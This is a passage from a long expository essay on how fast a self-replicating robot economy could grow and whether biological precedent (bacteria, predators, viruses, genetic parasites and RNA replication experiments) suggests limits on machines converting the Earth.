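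Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy than in a normal one. At 5% interest, a factory that takes two years to build costs an investor about 10% extra. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than doubled in those two years. Binder therefore assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

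### Ore and oil

As good deposits run out, mines need more equipment for each tonne they produce. Binder finds that if all mining and drilling needed twice as much equipment, growth with plants running round the clock would fall from 0.79 a year to 0.70. If they needed twenty times as much, it would fall to 0.17, and the economy would take four years to double. Most of that drop comes from oil and gas. He estimates that building the capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Solar power with batteries would cut growth to 0.45 a year, or a doubling every year and a half, not counting construction delays.

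Metals are less of a problem at first. Binder's figures for them deserve some caution, because they come from appendices that he wrote with heavy help from AI and calls less polished than the main text. By the time the economy had grown tenfold, miners would be working ore that contains about 0.15% copper. At around 0.1%, copper stops forming separate mineral grains and is held within ordinary silicate rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical uses, though the cables and motors have to be bigger.

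Tenfold growth is a little over three doublings, so present methods can account for little more than the beginning of a conversion of the Earth. To use the whole crust, an economy would soon need designs that use the crust's common elements, as Freitas's rock-eating lichens did.

### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates are for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no present economy has. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output and would have to reach 17% for the fastest growth. Construction would have to rise from under 5% to nearly 20%.

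In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the change using a simplified table of 71 sectors. He starts from full automation, keeps people's consumption at its present level and looks for the fastest path. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy output takes much longer to double because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. Energy is also the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else uses it.

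If plants keep their current operating hours, energy production first doubles after 4.1 to 4.3 years. The second doubling takes less than two years, and the third about a year and a half. Running plants round the clock would shorten the first doubling to 2.4 years, but adding half-year construction delays and a savings rate of 50% would bring it back to 4.3. An estimate of about four years is roughly right across the cases that Binder considers plausible, but it excludes the time needed to develop the robots.

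Binder also considers a simpler model in which investors set up a separate robot economy and put a fixed share of national income into it each year. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the robot economy itself keeps doubling.

Dismantling existing buildings and equipment helps only a little. Binder let his model demolish some of them, from a total stock worth about $50 trillion, and reuse the parts. Even with unrealistically good recovery, this brought the first doubling of energy forward by a few months at most. One reason is that people are using most of the stock, and the model does not allow their standard of living to fall. Machines that disregarded people would not face that constraint, but they would still be limited because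 much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making turbines.

### Energy payback time

Every machine takes energy to build, so power stations have to supply the energy for their own replacements and additions before they can supply anything else. A power source's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If all its output went into building more of the same, the energy supply would grow at a rate of 1 divided by the payback time, as the robots did. An economy that relies on that source can't keep growing faster than this.

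Today's large solar installations take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. At best, that allows solar capacity to double every eight months, with no energy left over for robots or steel. But much of the energy used to make a panel goes into glass, metal and other parts that let it survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough.

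Suppose engineers made solar panels as a thin plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, and each kilogram took 40 MJ to produce. A square metre would then take 4 MJ to make. In a sunny place it might deliver an average of 40 watts, or about 3.5 MJ a day, so it would generate the energy used to make it in a little over a day. Cables, batteries and long-distance lines would take far more energy to make than the film. If they took eight times as much, the panels would need about ten days to replace the energy used for everything, and the shortest doubling time would be about a week. Building the factories would take energy too, and since most of them would always be nearly new, they would have had little time to make up for it. A doubling time of weeks seems a fair guess for the whole system.

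Nobody mass-produces a panel like that. The payback time also sets only an upper limit on growth, and a slower sector such as chipmaking could keep growth well below it. But present solar panels take a year to return the energy used to make them mostly because they are built to last.

### Doublings that get shorter

Binder assumes that technology stays fixed. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what happens when technology also improves. Forethought calls the piece a rough note and says it has limited confidence in the methods.

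Their estimate for the early doublings agrees with Binder's. American manufacturing produced about half as much value in 2022 as its physical capital was worth, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They think better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. A second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, paying for itself in five months. Including the cost of rapidly building new factories raises this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human office work brings it back to about one. The two methods are not fully independent, since both rely on present prices and Binder had suggested the first. The appendix ends with a more cautious estimate than the main text, putting the first doublings at "a few years".

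After that, Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper to make with experience, as most manufactured goods do. In related industries, costs have typically halved after output doubled between one and five times. If a robot costs half as much to make, robots can multiply twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, about a billion times as many as people had built by 2025. Growth on that scale would leave a lot of room for costs to fall. In their cautious calculation, robots end up doubling every few days, and in their middle one, every few hours.

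The fastest version of the calculation gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is not believable for machines that have to dig up their own materials. It relies on a learning curve that includes no physical limits, so the doubling time keeps falling the further the curve is extended. A more realistic limit comes from living things. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains and can do fairly complicated things. On that basis, the estimate is that robots might eventually double their numbers in days or weeks at the fastest.

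### Are small machines faster?

They expect such speeds partly because small things are quicker to build. A small machine has more surface for its mass, so it can take in material faster. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than whales.

But bacteria also get a head start from their food, because many of them take in sugars and amino acids that other organisms have already made. A machine that starts with rock has to crush it, separate out the useful elements and break strong chemical bonds, which takes a lot of energy. Plants don't get this head start, and some duckweeds still double in less than two days using little more than light, air and water. But duckweed is only a partial counterexample, because it doesn't have to make steel, and it gets its carbon from the air and its minerals already dissolved.

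The advantage in surface area also disappears as the machines accumulate, because a thick layer of them takes in light and loses heat only at its surface, as one large object would. And each tiny machine has to carry everything it needs to copy itself, whereas an excavator can be built with steel made elsewhere.

None of this rules out doubling in days. Davidson and Hadshar are interested in machines that could rebuild a whole modern economy, so they set bacteria aside as too simple. A replicator that turned the Earth into copies of itself would not need that ability. Fast copying is therefore most plausible for simple machines that live on ready-made organic matter, which they would run out of at the edge of the biosphere.

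### Bottlenecks and closure

A single missing part can stop exponential growth. Suppose the 100 robots need one computer chip for each new robot, and the loop can't make the chips. If outsiders sell it 10 chips a year, it can build only 10 robots a year, even when it has a million robots and supplies nearly all of its own mass.

Davidson and Hadshar admit that their long-run calculation leaves out factories and other equipment, and that any type of capital that was slow to become cheaper could slow the growth of the rest. Binder's tables include those other sectors, but a 398-row table combines thousands of products in each row, so it can't show whether a particular lubricant or lens comes from a single plant.

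Human labour could be a missing part of the same sort. Binder considers an economy in which people still have to do one task in 20. Everyone who had been doing the other 19 could move to that one, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. This is a reasonable answer to someone who doubts that the economy could grow much, but it is much weaker as an argument that the economy could convert the Earth, because 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings. People's share of the work would have to fall below one part in 8,000 for 13 doublings and below one in four billion for 32, so in practice closure would have to be complete.

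Binder wrote in August 2026 that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. There are few autonomous robots, and the machine tools for building more are also scarce. AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers, but he did not think any were close to doing all the work people do.

People might also refuse to let such an economy run. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That is true of the growth rates, which apply only once machines can do everything. Binder's argument for the likelihood is political. A country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer and better armed than one that refused them, so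 some country would eventually allow them. That advantage is a reason for a country to let its machines multiply for a while, but not for anyone to let them take the last of the farmland.

### Counting the doublings

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much sunlight, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach that level. If the first two doublings took the six or seven years that Binder allows for the transition, and the rest took fourteen months each, an economy running on sunlight would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs after about twenty years. If the later doublings took a week each, it would reach that point within about three months after the transition. An economy that ran on fusion or other fuel would release enough heat to warm the Earth by 4°C after nine doublings.

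Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the human-made objects in use weighed about 10¹⁵ kg, excluding water, and that this mass had been doubling roughly every 20 years. Growing from that mass to the mass of the crust would take about 25 doublings, and growing to the mass of the planet would take about 32. At fourteen months each, 32 doublings would take less than 40 years. Starting from machines alone would take a few more doublings, because they weigh far less than the concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt that make up most of the total.

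The doublings could not all happen at that speed. If mass and energy use grew in step, the economy would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁸ kg when it was using all the sunlight. That is six thousand times the mass of everything people have built, but only about 0.02% of the crust. The economy would need 12 more doublings to use up the crust, or about 20 to use up the planet, and it would have no more sunlight to power them, so by then it would hardly matter whether the machines could copy themselves in a year or a week.

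## Why living things have not turned the Earth into one organism

Living things are the only replicators that anyone has watched for long, so they are the obvious source of evidence on the limits of copying. Bacteria have existed for at least three and a half billion years, and some can double in 20 minutes, yet no kind of bacterium has turned the whole planet into copies of itself. The argument from precedent is that machines would do no better. A user called delmoi made this argument in *Grey Vs. Blue?* (2006), a discussion thread on MetaFilter: "If grey goo were possible, it would have evolved already."

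*It's a Smaller World*, a Project Syndicate newspaper column about nanotechnology, also compares self-copying nanomachines to bacteria. It predicts that the machines would face the same limits as bacteria, which can't travel far without being carried and run out of raw material. But it also says that bacteria "took over the world billions of years before we humans showed up", which is not reassuring. Both statements are true because the limits apply to any one kind of bacterium, while it took all kinds together to take over the world.

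### Two days to the mass of the Earth

A cell of the gut bacterium *E. coli* weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg. If its descendants doubled in number every 20 minutes, they would weigh as much as the Earth after 132 doublings, or 44 hours. Michael Crichton wrote in *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) that one day would be enough, but after a day the colony would weigh only about 4,700 tonnes.

In a real one-litre flask of broth, bacteria stop growing after about 40 doublings, or 13 hours, because they have used up the sugar or the oxygen. By then they weigh roughly a gram.

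Freitas cites an estimate that 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria are alive today. One cell doubling every 20 minutes could produce that many in 34 hours, and bacteria have existed for some 90 trillion 20-minute periods. For nearly all of that time, then, births and deaths must have almost exactly balanced. One extra doubling every hundred million years would by now have produced a mass of bacteria greater than the Earth's.

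A constant death rate couldn't match the birth rate that precisely for that long. Any slight mismatch would eventually lead to extinction or a planet of bacteria. Whatever holds bacteria back therefore has to get stronger as they become more crowded, as shortages and many natural enemies do.

### Food and light

Freitas's calculation about sulphur applied a rule, popularised by the chemist Justus von Liebig in the 1840s, that growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to need. Marine algae, for example, need about 16 atoms of nitrogen for every atom of phosphorus. If a patch of sea has enough nitrogen for ten tonnes of algae and enough phosphorus for twelve, it can grow only ten tonnes, and adding phosphorus won't increase that.

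Iron is the scarce nutrient over much of the open ocean. In 1995, in an experiment called IronEx II, the crew of a research ship spread about half a tonne of dissolved iron over some 70 square kilometres of the equatorial Pacific. Chlorophyll in the water rose more than twentyfold. Most of the increase came from diatoms, which are fairly large algae. The smallest cells also grew faster, but microscopic grazers ate them nearly as fast as they multiplied. The bloom faded once the iron ran out.

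Iron makes up about 5% of the Earth's crust, so plankton lack it only because they can't get at it. Oxygen in seawater turns dissolved iron into rust, which sinks. Microscopic machines drifting in the sea might have the same problem, but an economy with mines and ore ships would not.

The supply of energy has limited life less than one might expect. By Freitas's figures, photosynthesis runs on about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, which is seven times what humanity uses but only about a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Much of the land is too dry or too cold for plants, and much of the sea lacks nutrients. Photosynthesis also stores at most about 6% of the light energy that reaches a leaf. Machines that could do without fresh water and soil could therefore use hundreds of times as much energy as all living things do before reaching the limits set by sunlight and heat.

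### Viruses and grazers

A lack of nutrients can't be the whole explanation, because many cells keep dividing while their numbers stay the same. *Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, dominates large regions of the ocean. Its cells divide in step with the daily cycle of light and dark, but its abundance is stable over long periods, so cells must die about as fast as new ones form.

The usual estimate is that viruses kill 10–40% of marine microbes every day. *Quantifying Viral Lysis in Microalgae Using Cell‐Free rRNA*, published in September 2026, still gives that range. *Time Series Data Provide Insights into the Evolution and Abundance*, a 2024 paper on an abundant ocean virus, gives 10–20% for bacteria. *Auxiliary Metabolic Gene Functions in Pelagic and Benthic Viruses* puts viral mortality as high as 90% at depths below 1,000 metres. That is presumably a share of all deaths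 rather than a daily rate, since slow-growing bacteria in cold, deep water could hardly replace 90% of their cells every day.

These figures are uncertain, though they are often repeated. Mruwat, Carlson and colleagues (2020), in *A single-cell polony method reveals low levels of infected Prochlorococcus*, found published estimates ranging from zero to over 200% a day, and could not tell how much of the variation was biological rather than a result of the methods. Most methods measure something indirect, such as how fast free viruses appear in the water, and estimate deaths from it using assumptions that nobody has tested well in the wild.

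To detect infections inside cells, researchers sorted *Prochlorococcus* from seawater, fixed thousands of the cells in a thin gel, and copied any viral DNA until each infected cell produced a visible spot. In samples taken every four hours in the North Pacific in the summer of 2015, only 0.35–1.6% of the cells were infected. They calculated that these infections accounted for 0.35–4.8% of daily mortality. Viruses able to infect such bacteria were two to four times as common as *Prochlorococcus* itself, so most encounters between virus and cell must not have led to infection.

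Frémont, Beckett and colleagues (2026) report in *Coexistence of Photosynthetic Marine Microorganisms, Viruses and Grazers* that most deaths among such bacteria in these waters come from grazing by zooplankton, which include single-celled hunters as well as small animals. The exact share of deaths from each cause is hard to work out. *Disentangling top-down drivers of mortality underlying diel population dynamics of Prochlorococcus*, an analysis of samples from the same region that summer, notes that slower growth and faster death can have the same effect on a cell count.

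The effect of viruses on microbes varies across the ocean. *Viral Dynamics in the Tropical Pacific Ocean* compares two stations, one inside a warm eddy and one outside it. At most depths outside the eddy, viruses killed 86–99% as many bacteria as growth added, compared with 25–35% inside. Frémont and colleagues describe a lasting hot spot of infection between the subtropical and subpolar North Pacific. In the North Atlantic, viruses are important at low and middle latitudes, while grazers dominate north of about 56°.

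So the 10–40% range is a reasonable summary for the ocean as a whole, but conditions vary too much for it to be a good guide to any one species in any one place. The exact split matters less to the argument from precedent than the fact that two different kinds of enemy can each cancel most of a population's growth, and machines might well acquire one kind and not the other.

A cell burst by a virus also affects other organisms differently from one that is eaten. Its contents spill into the water, where other microbes use them, a process oceanographers call the viral shunt. Frémont and colleagues note that this should increase recycling and the growth of new algae, while leaving less food for larger animals. Some of the debris may instead clump together and sink, taking its nutrients with it. Even so, viruses could on balance make the ocean more productive while killing a large share of its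 cells every day.

### Kill the winner

Viruses also affect which cells become common. *Assessment of Explicit Representation of Dynamic Viral Processes* describes a model called "kill the winner", in which viruses do the most damage to the bacteria that compete best for resources.

Suppose a virus infects only one kind of bacterium, and each infected cell releases 50 new viruses. The number of viruses holds steady if, on average, one of those 50 infects another cell before it breaks down. More than one succeeds when the bacterium is common, so the virus spreads, but fewer than one succeeds when the bacterium is rare, so the virus declines. The virus therefore tends to hold the bacterium near a particular density, even if the water becomes richer in food. The extra food goes to bacteria that this virus can't infect.

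This limit applies almost entirely to individual lineages. It prevents one strain from taking over by making room for others.

The evidence from the sea that viruses limit bacteria is mixed. *Frequent pulse disturbances shape resistance and resilience in tropical marine microbial communities* cites as support that viruses were more common where bacteria were and that no bloom occurred. The first observation is weak support, because viruses would be more common near their hosts even if they did nothing to limit them. *Prochlorococcus* also seems to be a dominant bacterium that has survived well, with very few of its cells infected.

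But one sample of seawater can hold hundreds of genetically distinct populations of *Prochlorococcus*, and viruses may keep each of them in check while the group as a whole stays abundant. Mruwat and colleagues suggest that resistance to viruses partly explains the low infection rate. Frémont and colleagues likewise conclude from their models that realistic simulations should include moderate to strong resistance. Neither result shows that viruses are unimportant, since viruses may be the reason the cells are so varied.

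Farmers do the reverse when they plant the same variety across a whole region. By 1970, about 85% of American hybrid maize carried a genetic trait called Texas cytoplasm, which made the plants' tassels sterile and saved seed companies from removing them by hand. A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight produced a toxin that especially harmed plants with this trait. The disease spread from the South to the Corn Belt within one season and destroyed about 15% of the national crop.

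Seed companies went back to ordinary maize. Average yields had dropped from 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970, but in 1971 they reached 88. The blight had ended Texas cytoplasm as a commercial lineage, while American maize as a whole had about one bad harvest.

The recovery was quick because breeders still had other varieties and knew which ones to plant. A machine economy with only one design for its control computers could do much worse than the maize growers. But one that kept a few alternative designs in storage, and was able to switch to them, could recover in much the same way.

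### Why the land is green

Predators can also protect whatever their prey would otherwise eat. This is ecology's best support for the hope that grey goo's enemies would save the Earth, because grey goo is in effect a herbivore with an unusually broad diet.

In 1960 the ecologists Nelson Hairston, Frederick Smith and Lawrence Slobodkin proposed that so much vegetation on land goes uneaten because predators and parasites keep herbivore numbers down. Herbivores seldom strip plants bare, so they can't usually be short of food, and the three ecologists didn't think the weather could reliably limit herbivore numbers. This explanation became known as the green world hypothesis.

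Some of the best evidence comes from places that have lost their predators. James Estes and John Palmisano reported in 1974 that islands in the Aleutians with plenty of sea otters had thick kelp beds. Around islands where hunters had wiped out the otters, sea urchins had eaten most of the kelp. In Venezuela, a reservoir turned hilltops into islands too small for jaguars and other large predators. John Terborgh and colleagues found in 2001 that leaf-cutter ants, howler monkeys, iguanas and rodents there were 10 to 100 times as dense as on the mainland, and that few young trees survived.

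The main objection is that much plant material is poor food for animals. Leaves contain poisons and little protein, and trees, which hold roughly 70% of the carbon in living things, consist mostly of wood that few animals can digest. A 1993 comparison by Hélène Cyr and Michael Pace found that herbivores typically eat about 18% of new plant growth on land and about 51% in water, where algae have no wood.

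Some herbivores also go hungry. The viral disease rinderpest was once the main limit on the number of wildebeest in the Serengeti. After it disappeared from the herds, the population grew from about 250,000 in the early 1960s to about 1.3 million by the late 1970s. The increase ended because there was too little grass in the dry season, not because lions and hyenas stopped it.

The world is green partly because of predators and partly because plants are hard to eat. The second reason would give little protection against machines. A wood-fired power station can burn lignin, the tough compound that most animals cannot digest, and a bulldozer can clear thorny plants. The remaining protection is predators, and they protect the kelp only while there are enough of them.

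### What life did as a whole

All known life descends from a single ancestral population of cells. In that sense, one lineage did take over the planet, including the sea, most of the land surface and the rock down to at least three kilometres. It could spread this far only because its descendants changed. A cell that needs warm sugar water can't colonise a glacier or a hot spring, but its descendants eventually colonised both. This variation allowed life in general to cover the Earth, while also keeping any one kind of bacterium from doing so.

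Cyanobacteria, the group that includes *Prochlorococcus*, went further and transformed the atmosphere by releasing oxygen as waste. For a long time iron and volcanic gases used up the oxygen, but about 2.4 billion years ago it began to accumulate in the air, an event geologists call the Great Oxidation. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. It also turned most of the iron dissolved in the sea to rust, which is one reason plankton now lack iron and steelmakers have rich ore.

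Freitas puts the oxygen now in the air at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ kg, some 450 times the mass of all living things on the newer estimate of biomass. Plants and algae make oxygen with chloroplasts, which descend from cyanobacteria that other cells swallowed. Nearly all photosynthesis on Earth still uses the method of that one group, even though viruses and grazers have killed huge numbers of its cells. A machine lineage that changed the atmosphere in a similar way could harm anyone who needed the old one, even if it never converted the whole planet into itself.

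Living things fix about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon a year. At that rate they would process a mass equal to the crust's in about 250 million years, yet they have still not converted the crust. Little of the carbon accumulates, because it stays in living matter for only about five years on average before respiration, fire or decay releases it.

One of the MetaFilter commenters, Smedleyman, warned that dead goo, unlike dead plankton, would not return its nutrients to the system. Another, Chuckles, replied that biological waste is food only because organisms evolved that could digest it, and that the same could happen with any other waste. That may be right over a long enough period if the waste contains usable energy, but rusted steel and broken glass contain very little. Worn-out machines could pile up, and the ground mined for their materials would stay dug up.

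The history of life is therefore good evidence that a single unvarying strain won't dominate a planet for long. It is much weaker evidence that the total amount of self-replicating machinery will stay small, because the things that have limited the amount of life, such as decay and the difficulty of getting iron in mid-ocean, need not apply to machines.

### Designs that evolution never reached

No animal has smelted iron in bulk without first becoming intelligent, and no plant has grown a silicon solar panel or a nuclear reactor. If these designs never arose for natural selection to act on, we can't infer from their absence in nature how well they would spread.

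*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an essay on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives three reasons why evolution misses things that engineers can build. Selection is slow. Every new feature starts as a small accident in an existing design. And changes that help only if they happen together are very unlikely to happen. The essay illustrates the last point with a nerve in the giraffe that runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat. Rerouting it would take several changes that are useless on their own.

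The first reason is much weaker for microbes than for giraffes. By the essay's calculation, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through 100,000 interbreeding organisms, which is about eleven days for a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes. In another example from the essay, five useful genes are each present in a tenth of a population, so only one organism in 100,000 has all five. Sex tends to break up such a set, but a bacterium that had all five genes would pass them to both of its daughters.

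Some people think evolution has searched the possible designs very thoroughly. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?*, a forum post, quotes Jacob Cannell's claim that evolution reliably produces designs in which nothing can improve without something else getting worse. His examples include eyes that can detect single photons and cells that process information using close to the minimum energy physics allows. KirkJobSluder argued on MetaFilter that a microbe that could eat anything ought to dominate every ecosystem, and since nobody has found one, eating everything is probably inefficient. Each type of food needs its own enzymes, which work well only within a certain range of temperature and acidity.

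This is a serious argument against a grey goo that would live as bacteria do, but evolution has not found every useful design. bhauth argues in *grey goo is unlikely* that life can already do nearly everything useful at that scale, but also claims to have designed a more efficient way of fixing carbon dioxide than any that plants use. If the design works, billions of years of evolution did not find an available improvement to one of the most important reactions on Earth.

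The argument is much weaker for large, hot machines. By bhauth's own account, life can't work at 200°C because the flexible molecules it depends on would fall apart, and iron melts at 1,538°C. One deep-sea snail armours its foot with iron sulphide scales, but it builds them chemically in the warm water near volcanic vents, and no series of small improvements leads from that process to a blast furnace.

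Nuclear power has the same problem, because a tonne of uranium can form a reactor but a gram can't form even a weak one. About two billion years ago, at Oklo in what is now Gabon, groundwater concentrated enough uranium for natural reactors to run on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. This was probably possible only because the Great Oxidation had put oxygen into the water, which let it dissolve uranium. As far as anyone knows, no organism ever used the power.

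It is less clear whether solar panels would outcompete plants. A good panel turns more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store 1–2% of it. But KirkJobSluder objected that Drexler was wrong to treat leaves and solar cells as equivalents, because a leaf uses its energy to turn air and water into more plant. Making another panel takes a mine, a furnace and a factory. The panel's higher efficiency gives it an advantage over a leaf only if the whole economy behind it can copy itself quickly, so bacteria and plants are poor models for that economy.

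A selection effect also makes the long record less reassuring than it looks. If a microbe had eaten its planet's entire biosphere, nobody would have evolved there to observe it, so people were bound to find themselves on a planet where that hadn't happened. The record is still some evidence, because smaller disasters of the same kind could have left traces.

Humans are a recent exception. Humans and their livestock now make up about 96% of the mass of all mammals, and the things people have built weigh about as much as the dry mass of all living matter. Evolution took more than three billion years to produce an animal that could design blast furnaces and nuclear reactors, and that animal then took only a few thousand years to get from the first smelted metal to nuclear power. If a self-copying economy can exist only after something has learned to smelt metal, we would expect none in the first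 three billion years, whether or not such an economy could convert the Earth.

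## Parasites inside a copying system

If every system that copies itself also ends up copying freeloaders, a machine economy would acquire parasites made from its own parts and designs. This argument doesn't depend on biological viruses, which can't infect a steelworks.

Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) give the most general argument of this kind in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*. Their example is a molecule of RNA (the single-stranded relative of DNA) that carries the instructions for an enzyme that copies RNA. The molecule also carries a signal by which the enzyme recognises what to copy. In living things this signal is much shorter than the instructions for the enzyme.

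Suppose a copying error deletes part of the instructions but leaves the signal. The shortened molecule can't produce the enzyme, but any enzyme nearby will still copy it. Copying it takes less time and material, so it multiplies faster than the complete molecule, and further deletions make it faster still. The process could continue until only the signal remained. Viroids, tiny RNAs that infect plants and carry no genes, come close to this.

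The molecule would be safe only if the signal extended through all of the instructions, so that any deletion also ruined the signal. A perfect immune system would be equivalent, because it would have to check all of every molecule against the original. Checking takes energy and time, and it brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Molecules that check less will then multiply faster and take over, which makes the population vulnerable again.

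The argument assumes that copying is accurate enough for heredity but not perfect, that copiers will copy any molecule with the right signal, and that resources are limited. It also assumes that the signal can change in small steps without failing, so a population can lose its protection gradually.

### The price of a defence

Koonin and colleagues put the argument into two equations. Let *R* be the number of complete replicators and *P* the number of parasites, which copy *q* times faster. A defence of strength *e* divides the parasites' copying rate by 1 + *e* and the replicators' own rate by 1 + *αe*, where *α* measures what the defence costs. If both kinds break down at the same rate *b*, and *S* is the share of resources still unused, then

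*dR*/*dt* = *R*²*S*/(1 + *αe*) − *bR*

*dP*/*dt* = *qRPS*/(1 + *e*) − *bP*

The first equation has *R*² because one replicator has to meet another to be copied. When the replicators are holding steady, a few parasites that arrive will die out only if

(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *q*

Without a defence the left side is 1, so any faster parasite gets in. With a defence, the result depends heavily on *α*. If parasites copy nine times faster, the replicators can keep them out by copying 8% more slowly when *α* is 0.01, but must copy at less than a ninth of their normal speed when *α* is 0.1. If *α* is above one ninth, no defence is strong enough to keep these parasites out.

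In one of the reviews printed with the paper, Eric van Nimwegen accepted the evolutionary argument but not the physics that Koonin and colleagues used to support it. They had written that the laws of thermodynamics make copying errors unavoidable. He answered that copying can be made as accurate as desired with enough energy, and that *E. coli* makes only about one error for every thousand copies of its genome. Koonin and colleagues then added the words "given a finite energy supply" and changed "thermodynamic" instability to "evolutionary" in several places. Van Nimwegen also suggested that some well-defended replicators might survive indefinitely beside others that parasites could infect.

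A later analysis, in which all three took part, further weakens the claim that parasites are inevitable. *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) works out every long-run outcome of the same equations. In a well-mixed population, where any parasite can meet any host, either the parasites destroy everything or the hosts get rid of them, except at one exact and unlikely balance of the numbers. A parasite-free population is stable for as long as it has a defence that is effective and uses few resources. Lasting coexistence otherwise appears only when the parasite, like many viruses, gets its materials from its host instead of competing with it for the same supply.

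### RNA in a test tube

The idea that parasites shrink came partly from an experiment in Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, reported in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967). The researchers put RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, in a tube with purified Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with more enzyme and raw material, and they repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the wait to five minutes, so only the molecules that finished copying first were likely to get into the next tube.

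After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. Its total weight grew 2.6 times faster, and because each molecule was shorter, the number of molecules grew 15 times faster. According to a later review, *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises.

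But this RNA had no host to ruin. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out that the molecules never copied themselves, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Because every tube contained copying machinery, losing the genes did no harm, and the total output of RNA went up.

Qβ replicase may also be unusually prone to parasites. *In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* compares it with the equivalent enzyme from another virus, MS2. With no RNA added, the Qβ enzyme began producing small, fast-copying RNAs within about five to ten minutes, while the MS2 enzyme produced none in 75 minutes. This doesn't rule out MS2 parasites that arise by deletion, which is a different process. But it suggests caution in generalizing from the longer experiments described next, because they also used Qβ replicase.

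### Hosts and parasites in droplets

In experiments by Norikazu Ichihashi's group in Japan, the host RNA carries the gene for the main part of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The experimenters supply everything needed to turn that gene into protein. A host that loses the gene becomes a parasite, and if parasites crowd out all the hosts, copying stops.

Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, kept this RNA in about two billion water droplets suspended in oil. Every five hours, for 120 rounds, they replaced 80% of the droplets with fresh ones and stirred the mixture so that droplets merged and split. Parasites about 220 units long appeared within two rounds and at first outnumbered the hosts, which were about 2,040 units long.

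The hosts then evolved resistance. When the experimenters put equal amounts of the original host and an early parasite together for three hours, the parasite multiplied about 200-fold and the host less than twofold. A host from round 99 multiplied about 700-fold alongside the same parasite, which hardly copied at all. By then, a new parasite had evolved that could multiply about 20-fold alongside that host. A host from round 115 resisted this new parasite too, but another had appeared that could exploit it.

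The new parasites were about 1,070 and 510 units long, which does not fit the simple rule that shorter is better. Furubayashi and colleagues think the hosts' enzyme had come to require an extra signal in the middle of the gene, so a parasite had to keep that stretch to be copied. If so, the hosts had moved part of the way towards the perfect protection in Koonin's argument, by making parasites carry more of the complete molecule.

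*Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi, 2022) continued the experiment to 240 rounds. For roughly the last 50 rounds, three host lineages and two parasite lineages coexisted in fairly steady proportions. One host's enzyme copied all five. Two more runs, both started from the mixture at round 76, also ended with several hosts and parasites coexisting, though with different mutations.

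These parasites never stopped the system from growing. To survive a fivefold dilution every round, the RNA had to multiply fivefold per round on average, or about 560 doublings over the 1,200 hours. The experiment shows that a copying system can carry parasites for a very long time and still grow fast enough to persist. It doesn't show how a population would cope with shortages, because the fresh droplets supplied all the raw material and most of the machinery.

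The droplets probably made this possible. If parasites are scattered at random and average one per droplet, about 37% of droplets will contain none, and hosts there can multiply undisturbed until the next stirring. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* (Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2022) simulated the process and found that hosts and parasites persisted together more often with 10,000 compartments than with 3,000. A second host could also join them if it resisted the parasite. One host with two parasites never lasted, because the faster parasite eliminated the slower one.

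Compartments can also favour cooperation. In a computer model by Szilágyi, Kovács and colleagues (2020), *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells*, primitive cells need several different genes, and a cell that lacks one can't grow. Three genes joined end to end take three times as long to copy as a single gene. Joined genes still took over, because cells that had them were more likely to pass on a complete set. In runs where joined genes never broke apart, the single genes disappeared. Selection between cells was enough to overcome the single genes' faster copying, an advantage they shared with parasites, although they weren't true parasites because each did something useful.
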